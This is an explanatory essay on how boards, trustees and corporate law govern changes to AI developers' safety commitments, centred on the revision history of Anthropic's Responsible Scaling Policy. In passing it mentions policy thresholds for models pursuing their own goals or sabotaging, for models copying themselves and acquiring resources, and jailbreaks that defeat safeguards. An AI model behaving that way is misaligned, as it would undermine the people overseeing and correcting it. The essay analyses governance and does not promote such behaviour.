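# Who can change an AI developer's safety commitments when boards, trustees and delegates decide

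## Safety commitments and the people entitled to change them

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will limit catastrophic risks from its AI. The new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with a body of trustees. Shareholders, employees, customers and the public had no vote on the change.

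The pledge was a safety commitment, which is a developer's published statement of what it will or will not do to limit severe risks from its AI systems. Developers usually keep their main commitments in one document, called a safety framework. A typical framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, and pairs them with safeguards the developer promises to have ready. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) described its framework as voluntary and as a "living document" when it explained the February rewrite.

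If a developer can rewrite its own safety commitment, the commitment is only as firm as it is difficult to rewrite. At AI developers, most people with a stake in such a change act through directors, trustees or delegates instead of voting on it themselves, an arrangement known as representative governance. These representatives might slow change, so that a rule stays in force after people would prefer another (inertia). They might also slow changes that require less of the developer (loosening) to a different degree than changes that require more (tightening).

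A developer can drop a pledge and still do what it had pledged. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing in November, and until February its own policy had also required it to do so, at least on paper, though Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

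### Five decision rights, and two powers behind them

A decision right is a recognised power over a change. Five are worth separating: the rights to propose the change, be consulted on it, approve it, block it, and be told of it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements the safety policy, have the right to propose changes to it. The amendment clause gives trustees and other employees no way to propose a stricter text, though the board could presumably instruct the two executives to draft one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as a body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, has a right to be consulted, but this right does not let it block a change. The board must approve a change before it can take effect.

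A right to approve changes protects an existing safety commitment even if the holder does nothing, because the old rule stands until the holder approves a new one. Under a right to block changes, the new rule takes effect unless the holder acts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a blocking right over releases. Stokel-Walker reports that it can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power applies to what the company does under its policy and does not necessarily extend to the policy's wording.

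The right to be told of a change is the weakest right, and its value depends on timing. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and to log the differences. The public may therefore learn of a change on the day it starts to apply, too late to stop it from taking effect but still able to criticize it.

Anthropic's trustees have different rights over different decisions. They have only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy text, but they must approve some Risk Reports, the company's periodic public assessments of how dangerous its models are. Both the board and the trust must approve a report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. In February the trustees had a right to be consulted on the choice of outside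 reviewers for these reports, and in April Anthropic gave them the power to approve that choice. But all these rights are set out in a document that the board can amend after consulting the trustees, so the board could also remove them.

In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what a commitment means if a company can retreat from it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to the amendment process. That process specifies who must agree to a change, but the 2026 text requires no waiting period, supermajority or outside consent, so if the executives and the board agree, they can change the policy about as fast as they can meet.

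Two further powers matter as much as the five rights. One is the power to interpret the text, which Anthropic gives to the Responsible Scaling Officer. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic conceded in the same notice that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. A different judgement would have triggered the obligation without any change to the text, and a lenient reading can weaken a commitment in the same way.

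Several parties can share the power to interpret a commitment. Under the February text, Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, which makes tightening easy because only one of them needs to be worried. But the company decides whether the model counts as highly capable.

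The second power is choosing the people who decide. Anthropic's trustees are only consulted on the policy, but they can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, a majority of the board that approves it. This power is slow and imprecise. A trustee who dislikes one amendment has to weigh it against everything else a director does.

### The chain of representation

In a company, authority starts with the shareholders, or with a trust that holds some of their usual powers, and they choose the directors. The directors may delegate part of their work to a board committee, and they oversee the executives, who direct the safety staff. Proposals and information pass from each level to the one above. Delaware law sensibly protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, but this means that the people who propose changing a commitment will often also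 supply the facts the board uses to judge the change.

The public has no part in these decisions. Employees take part as subordinates, and nobody on the board represents them. Anthropic does give employees some rights to know and to speak up. Staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Reports, and the board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches.

The members of an industry body are firms, and each sends a delegate, usually an employee. Delegates sit on a governing board or elect one, and the board directs a secretariat, the permanent staff who draft documents and run meetings. A firm can normally tell its delegate how to vote, whereas shareholders can replace a director but cannot instruct one. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as agents for the shareholders guided by fiduciary duties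 (legal duties of loyalty and care), but the directors manage the business. Each member firm also forms its position through its own internal chain of decisions, so a shareholder in that firm is separated from any pledge the industry body makes by both the firm's chain and the body's.

### What Delaware law settles by default

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so much depends on the state's default rules. The basic rule, in section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, is that the board manages the company or directs its management unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the charter) provides otherwise. Every American state has an equivalent, according to Open Casebook, a corporate law textbook.

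Shareholders elect the directors and vote on most charter amendments. Under section 242, these amendments need a board resolution first and then, as a rule, a majority of the outstanding voting shares. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Ordinary policy does not need their consent, and a safety framework is ordinary policy unless it is written into the charter.

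Corporate law by itself lets a board change a safety commitment with almost no delay. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a seven-member board three votes can be enough. Directors can skip the meeting if all of them consent in writing. The board can also give most of its powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director. A company's charter or bylaws can set stricter requirements.

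Changing the board takes longer. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. If the company divides its directors into classes with staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove a director unless the charter provides otherwise. With three equal classes, they need two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. If the charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause.

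Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations. Section 102 of the Delaware Code allows an ordinary corporation to state its purpose as any lawful activity. Under the code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation must name a specific benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

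The balancing duty gives directors more discretion. A law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly refuse a price far above what their advisers thought it was worth, even if they considered Musk the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed whether he was the right one. The same discretion gives a board that keeps an expensive safety commitment an answer to shareholders who complain about lost profit, but it also allows a board that drops one to argue that the mission required it. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, when it said that developers that paused alone would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research.

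### Who can sue over the balance

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty under the public benefit provisions. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The provisions create no duty to the public or to the people a company affects, so a member of the public, an employee or a customer who thinks a board has sacrificed safety to revenue has no claim under them without owning enough stock.

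For Anthropic the difference is very large. A 2% stake comes to about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic announced in its Series H funding round. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reported that the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an offering priced at $83 a share. At that price about 24,100 shares are enough, so a mid-sized fund or a group of determined individuals could now qualify.

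A lawsuit over such a decision would be hard to win, because the statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read a memo on competition and voted to loosen a safety policy would probably meet that standard, as would a board that voted to tighten it.

### Where a commitment can be written

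The difficulty of changing a commitment depends heavily on the document that contains it. The table runs from the easiest place to the hardest.

| Place | Whose agreement a change needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or web page | Usually the executives who publish it | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Board-approved policy | A majority of the board | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
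| Charter | The board, then usually a majority of the voting shares | A public benefit corporation's stated purpose |
| Trust agreement | The parties named in its amendment terms | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Contract | Every other party to it | An agreement between a company and a stockholder |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator | OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general |
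| Statute | The legislature | California's SB 53 |

The Roadmap in the first row is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as not "hard commitments". The February policy names nobody who must approve a change to them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals, shows that the company recorded a goal on testing its own safeguards as completed on 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target, and removed it from the list on 19 October. Anthropic undertakes to "strive to avoid" making Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. The policy's formal amendment clause has no similar rule and requires the same consent for loosening the policy as for tightening it.

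The order in the middle of the table is rough. Once the board has proposed a charter amendment, a shareholder with a majority of the votes can usually pass it alone. If that shareholder also picks the board, the charter is hardly more difficult to change than a policy. Changing a contract depends on whether the other party will agree. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with its stockholders despite the board's general authority, so an investor could in principle bargain for a say over a safety commitment, and could later give up that say in exchange for something else. How hard a trust agreement is to change depends on its terms; Stokel-Walker found that changing Anthropic's structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. Legal duties are the hardest to change. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish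 frameworks, so there are some duties no board can remove, although companies still decide much of what the frameworks contain.

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary policy, and developers have so far entrenched little. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is one line long, while the detailed safeguards, and until February the pause pledge, have been in a policy that a board vote could change. The OpenAI memorandum, as Stokel-Walker describes it, secures two decision-making rights: the nonprofit foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee's right to halt a release. The specific safeguards a model must have before release are instead in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, further up the table.

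## Why control through representatives might slow change, and why it might not

Anthropic's directors can rewrite its safety policy by an ordinary vote. How much that vote hinders change depends on what the directors want, who else has to agree, and who decides which proposals reach them. Political scientists have studied the same problem in legislatures and constitutions for decades. Their models fit company boards fairly well, because a board also votes mostly on proposals that others have written.

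### Veto players

The best-known model comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. He defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. An alternative can replace the existing rule, or status quo, only if every veto player prefers it. Tsebelis calls the set of such alternatives the "winset" of the status quo and uses its size to measure how open a rule is to change. The rule stays if the winset is empty, while a small winset allows only small changes, which people may not think worth the trouble.

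Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, the set of changes that can pass, because any change that four players would accept is also acceptable to any three of them. Moving two veto players further apart along the same line never enlarges it either. A body that votes by majority, such as a board, leaves less room for change the more its members agree, because a united board behaves like one person, while a divided one can form different majorities around different packages.

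Adding a veto player may also make a rule no harder to change. If one player's preferences lie between those of two others, that player will prefer any change to the existing rule that both of the others prefer. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". His example is the French president, whose power to refuse to sign government decrees makes no difference when he belongs to the parliamentary majority but a large difference when he does not. Counting the people named in an amendment clause can therefore overstate how hard a rule is to change, because a chief executive, a safety officer and most directors amount to one veto player if they want the same thing.

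Removing vetoes can make change much faster. Until the Single European Act of 1987, governments in the European Council of Ministers normally decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The act let them decide by qualified majority. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The governments presumably also wanted a single market, so the voting rule was not the only cause. Still, voting thresholds matter wherever delegates vote on behalf of their organisations, as in standards work.

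A high voting threshold can keep a rule in place even after opinion has moved. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a later book chapter, Tsebelis places seven legislators along a line. If five of them must agree to a change, no rule between the third and fifth legislators can move. If six must agree, no rule between the second and sixth can move. He then supposes that opinion swings so far to one side that three of the seven hold positions beyond any held before. The rule can shift only slightly under the five-vote requirement. It cannot shift at all under the six-vote requirement, because the change needs the vote of the second legislator, who has not changed position. A seven-member board that decides by simple majority has much less of this inertia, since on a single issue the rule can follow the middle director.

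### Proposers and agents

Someone who approves a change can only compare the proposal with the fallback, which is whatever happens if the proposal fails. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which an official, called the agenda setter, proposes a single spending figure that voters can only accept or reject. In the model, the official wants to spend as much as possible, and so proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget that passes, and the official never proposes a cut, however many voters want one.

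A later change in Oregon came close to a test of this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its operating levy could fall back to very low spending, often to none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this guaranteed minimum sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no.

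The principal-agent problem also arises when officials write proposals for voters. One person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has somewhat different aims and often knows more about the matter. Romer and Rosenthal's typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it wants to pay for. They add that elections do not necessarily solve this, because a seat on a board takes time and money and so may attract mainly people with a strong interest in the service. An AI company's executives may believe just as sincerely that the company has to stay competitive to do any good, and its directors may have joined because they agreed.

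Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know the existing rule better than the proposed one and are unsure what the proposer wants. Directors who rely on the executives' own account of a new safety policy are in much the same position. Lupia's model also includes credible endorsements, which suggests that a right to be consulted could be useful. Trustees without a vote can still read a draft and object to it, and the directors then learn something the executives might not have told them.

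Every step between the public or the shareholders and the people who decide adds another agent. A commitment can stay in force because the agents are content with it, even when their principals are not. Because agents and principals can disagree, it can also change quickly in a direction the principals never wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose the strictness of a safety commitment can be placed on a single scale, and each person or body prefers the option closer to its ideal point. The current rule is at 7. The chief executive, who alone may propose changes, wants 4. A trust wants 8. The board's median member, who has equal numbers of directors on either side, wants 5. Preferences lie on a single scale, so a majority vote of the board goes the way the median member votes.

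The median director is 2 points away from the existing rule and will accept anything that is no further from 5, which means anything from 3 to 7. The trust is 1 point away from the rule and will accept anything from 7 to 9. (At the ends of these ranges they are indifferent, and the example assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent voter says yes.)

| Arrangement | Rules that could win approval | What happens to the executive's proposal of 4 |
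|---|---|---|
| The board approves | 3 to 7 | It passes |
| The board approves and the trust can block | Only 7 | It fails, as does anything else below 7 |
| The board approves after consulting the trust | 3 to 7 | It passes |
| The trust has chosen a board majority whose median is 8 | 7 to 9 | It fails, although the trust has no formal veto |

When the trust has a veto, the board's separate approval right adds nothing. The executive will not go above 7 and the trust will not go below it, so the two of them already block any change that the board, whose position lies between theirs, would block.

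A right to be consulted changes the result only if the trustees persuade somebody. If they move the median director's preferred position from 5 to 6, the board will accept nothing below 5. The executive then proposes 5 instead of 4, so the commitment loses two points instead of three.

Choosing the directors protects the trust as much as a veto would, provided the trust chooses them before the executive acts. If the executive acts first, the rule drops to 4. A new board with a median of 8 would then like to restore the earlier rule, but the executive is content with 4 and will not propose the change.

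The outcome also depends on the fallback. Suppose the commitment expires unless the company renews it, and that without it the company would stand at 0. The trust wants 8 but now prefers the executive's proposal of 4 to 0, so the proposal passes even though the trust has a veto. An expiry date can therefore make a veto useless, though it may be intended only to prevent outdated rules.

Now suppose a serious incident raises every ideal by 3 while the rule is still 7 and the original board is in office. The executive then wants 7, the median director 8 and the trust 11. The board and the trust would both prefer a rule of 8, but only the executive can propose a change, and it already has the rule it wants, so the rule stays at 7. If the incident had raised every ideal by 4, the executive would have proposed 8 and the board would have approved it, though the median director would have wanted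 9.

Whether the executive's exclusive right to propose changes favours loosening depends on who the executive is. An executive stricter than the board could use that right to keep a strict rule in place, even if directors wanted to relax it.

A board may be legally able to act without being asked, since Delaware's default rule would let the directors order a draft or replace the executive. A proposal right that exists only in a policy the board adopted is unlikely to constrain the board for long. Acting would still be difficult in practice, because directors would have to see the need for a stricter rule themselves and then get a technical draft from staff who report to the executive.

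Real policies also cover more than one issue, which makes deals possible. Suppose the company's disclosure of risks stands at 3 on a second scale, where the executive and the board want it to stay, while the trust wants 6. If all three keep their original ideals on strictness and the trust has a veto, a package that lowers strictness from 7 to 6.5 and raises disclosure from 3 to 4 brings each of them closer to what they want, measured by straight-line distance. The trust would agree to a loosening that it would have blocked if it had been proposed alone.

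An executive who can keep proposing new packages may do better still. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the votes so far, gets her favourite outcome whatever rule was in force at the start, even when the voters understand what she is doing. The proof needs a condition on preferences that holds when proposals can vary in many ways. That condition fails on the single scale above, because once the rule reaches 5 the median director will reject any further change.

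### Whether slow change is a good thing

A promise is more useful if other people can count on it. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, describes economic research, starting with Kydland and Prescott in 1977, on governments that can credibly commit to leaving the economy alone. He cites Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change the economic rules. The argument applies quite directly to AI developers. People who promise to hold back a dangerous model have the strongest reasons to break that promise when the model is ready and competitors are releasing theirs. A veto player with no financial stake in the release could hold them to it.

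The argument against requiring several bodies to approve changes is that AI changes quickly. A safety framework may name tests that newer models pass easily, or leave out a danger that nobody had thought of when the company wrote it. If three bodies have to agree on every correction, the company keeps running the wrong tests until they do. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the same problem in government, where having more veto players makes a government better able to commit itself but less able to adapt. Tsebelis declines to say which is preferable, since whether people want stability or speed depends on whether they like the existing rule.

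Veto players also make bad rules as hard to change as good ones. Tsebelis argues that countries with many veto players tend to keep whatever budget deficits they are used to, which were high in Italy and low in Switzerland and Germany. If a company started with a weak safety policy, a trust that could block changes to it would preserve that weak policy.

People who cannot change a rule often go around it. When President Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from France's right-wing government, the government put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In the United States, legal scholars cited in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argue that most of what now counts as constitutional law developed without formal amendment. This can cause problems later. According to *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023), the decision not to pursue amendments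 during the New Deal weakened the legitimacy of the federal agencies, and opponents still use that weakness against them. An AI developer could similarly interpret a threshold generously, or move a safeguard into a document nobody has to approve, while the official text still looked stable.

People can also get around a veto by abolishing it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses of parliament, which Denmark has abolished. They found that restrictive veto institutions were more likely to lose powers or disappear when their political make-up didn't consistently match the majority's. If the same is true of companies, a trust's veto is least secure when the trust disagrees with the people who could remove that veto.

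### Evidence from constitutions

Studies of whether formal amendment rules slow change have mostly looked at national constitutions, and their results conflict. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared amendment rules with how often countries changed their constitutions, using data on 790 current and former constitutions. The measures of formal difficulty were never statistically significant, and greater difficulty was often associated with more frequent amendment. A better predictor was what they call amendment culture, or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

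Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that this measure does not capture culture. The earlier constitution may have had different amendment rules, so its record may be a poor guide to the present one. And if the same forces were at work in both periods, the past rate will absorb the effect of the rules and make them look irrelevant. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the measure oddly makes American amendment culture look frozen, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution.

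In his own test, Tsebelis studied 94 democracies, leaving out authoritarian states because their constitutions may not constrain anyone. He scored each constitution for rigidity and weighted amendments by significance, so a minor correction counted for less than a change in the system of government. Countries with rigid constitutions made fewer significant amendments, while those with flexible ones varied more. He had predicted this variation because people may not want to amend a constitution even when it is easy to do so.

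The rigidity score mostly adds up the majorities that an amendment needs. A simple majority in one elected body counts as 0.5. Greece requires votes in two successive parliaments, one by three-fifths and one by simple majority, and scores 1.10. Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers but scores only 0.864, because Tsebelis counts two chambers with a similar party make-up as little more than one. Smaller hurdles, such as a delay between votes, add only 0.01. A company policy that a board can change by simple majority would score 0.5 by the same arithmetic, though Tsebelis did not design the score for companies. A trust veto would raise the score to 1.0, and a right of consultation would add very little.

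Tsebelis deliberately left the preferences of the people voting out of the score, although they are half of his own theory. Preferences depend on the subject of the amendment and are hard to compare across countries. But they probably explain a good part of what Ginsburg and Melton observed. In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter of the later book, Tsebelis accepts that amendments can be more frequent and more significant where the actors' preferences are close together. Some countries with a high formal bar amend their constitutions regularly, while others with a low bar seldom do. Mussel's dissertation, *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, traces part of this to how the party system and the voting rule together determine the actual number of veto players.

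Countries did not get their amendment rules at random, so these comparisons cannot settle the matter. They suggest that an AI developer's amendment clause is weak evidence of how hard its commitments are to change unless one also knows how much the views of the people named in the clause differ.

### What outsiders can observe

The time between revisions is the easiest to measure, since several developers date their versions. It is more informative to measure the time from an event that created a reason for change, such as an incident or a new capability, to the revision that dealt with it. If control through representatives slows change, these intervals should be longer where more bodies with different views must agree.

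Readers need to check a revision's text to tell whether it loosens or tightens the commitments, since one revision can loosen some provisions and tighten others. If loosening regularly takes weeks and tightening takes a year, the process slows tightening more than loosening. The worked example suggests looking first at who may propose changes.

Tracking which matters leave the approving body's control is also useful. If a safeguard moves from a board-approved policy to a web page, someone who compares only successive versions of the policy may record a deletion and miss where the safeguard went.

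A recorded refusal is the strongest evidence that a representative body can stop a change. If a board or trust has rejected a proposal, or sent it back and received a different one, its approval was not a formality. The absence of refusals proves much less, because an executive who knows what the board will accept does not propose anything else. A powerful board and a compliant one can therefore both have no rejections on record.

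A company can publish several versions a year that adjust definitions and reporting dates but leave the disputed provision unchanged, so frequent revision alone does not disprove inertia. This is why the weighting in Tsebelis's study matters. The revisions may also cover only what the executive was willing to propose. In the example, the rule could stay at 7 through any number of clerical updates after the incident, even though the board and the trust would both have voted for 8.

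## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten by its board

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, and the rule for amending it appears to have stayed nearly the same. This makes the policy a fairly good case for testing whether board approval slows revision.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the two executives still propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic described much the same rule when it launched the policy in 2023. The February 2026 rewrite kept the rule, and the changelog lists no amendment to it since.

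Version 3.4 appears to have stayed current at least until mid-November. On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called the July text the latest. On 12 November, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was an August risk report.

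### Nine versions

Until February 2026 the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-3 was the strictest level that Anthropic had defined in detail. Most revisions made several changes at once, so it is partly a matter of judgement whether each one tightened or loosened the policy.

| Version | Effective date | Days since the last | Main changes | Direction |
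|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Six months instead of three between full evaluations; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly loosening |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to write the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
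| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosening |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | No more pledge to pause; new Risk Reports, Roadmap and outside reviews | Loosening on conduct, tightening on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Mostly clarifying |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening |
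| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | A redefined threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; different rules for updates between Risk Reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | A narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff sure of seeing unredacted reports; a duty to disclose redactions | Mixed, mostly loosening |

Version 2.0 kept the central pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It added reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a role for outside experts. The revision counts as mostly a loosening because it relaxed several duties already in force. For example, under version 1.0, a model able to copy itself and acquire resources on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Under version 2.0, the same finding led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first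 considered, did not call for ASL-3.

Version 2.1 loosened the policy by dropping a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. Someone who read only Anthropic's web page would have thought the policy had been tightened, because the page listed a new weapons threshold, the division of an older research threshold into two, and a new commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, but not the dropped promise. Anthropic disclosed that change only in the changelog at the back of the policy, where it gave the reason that capability thresholds do not come naturally in neat levels.

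Version 2.2 changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded insiders working for a sophisticated state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

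It is hard to tell whether version 3.3 made the policy stricter or more lenient. Anthropic said the new weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either change. The current wording covers AI that could replace scarce world-class specialists for a well-funded team.

Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received fully unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises those to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. It cited its own growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change leaves fewer people able to notice when a public report omits something important. The new duty to disclose redactions works in the opposite direction, though Anthropic said its previous report had already met that requirement.

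The first four intervals between versions average 222 days and the last four about 34. The approval process was the same throughout, so if it had caused the long gaps, it should have caused long gaps in 2026 as well. The intervals seem more likely to reflect how long executives took to decide what they wanted and write it down. Large rewrites take longer. Version 2.0 came 392 days after the first version, and version 3.0 came 497 days after version 2.0. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time a draft spent in front of the board.

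### Where the text fell behind

The best evidence of inertia comes from Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had fallen short of the letter of the rules in four ways:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy with better ones, although on one reading the old text required a policy update first.
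- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best.
- In one area the tests did not establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold margin of scaling between the tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that none of the four problems had created more than minimal risk. It then dealt with three of them at least partly by changing the rules. It extended the evaluation interval from three months to six, clarified the rule on replacing tests, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because teams on a three-month cycle had spent their time running evaluations instead of improving them. That explanation is plausible, but the executives who proposed the change also managed the teams that had missed the three-month deadline.

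Version 2.0 also ended the board's advance approval of evaluations, which Anthropic found impractical because its best tests changed so often. It instead asked staff to argue, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold. Approval by representatives seems to have been too slow in this case. The directors still approved the policy, but no longer the tests used to decide when it applied.

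This inertia was mild. Staff wanted better tests than the ones the text still named, and for a time they used the better tests anyway. There is no sign that the board refused or delayed a proposal. Anthropic could also correct the text quickly when it wanted to. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed to two unclear passages, and the company published new wording within 37 days.

### What version 3.0 replaced

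In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic summarized the old pledge as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The pledge did not depend on what rivals would do in the same position, apart from the footnote that Williams and Freund point to.

For each dangerous capability, Version 3.0 split the commitment into two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the company's own plans are still firm. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

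The columns differ most for AI that automates AI research. For such AI, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a method of finding jailbreaks that outperforms the participants in its bounty programme. The recommendations in the industry column go much further. A developer should have a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could cause one by misusing them. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

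Anthropic treats safety as a collective-action problem, because the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. A promise to pause unilaterally could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

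Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be more than any one company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

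Incentives were also a problem. Anthropic still had to define the safeguards for its highest levels, and it acknowledged that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, which it said would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Thresholds create a similar temptation, because when crossing one obliges a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that it is still some way off.

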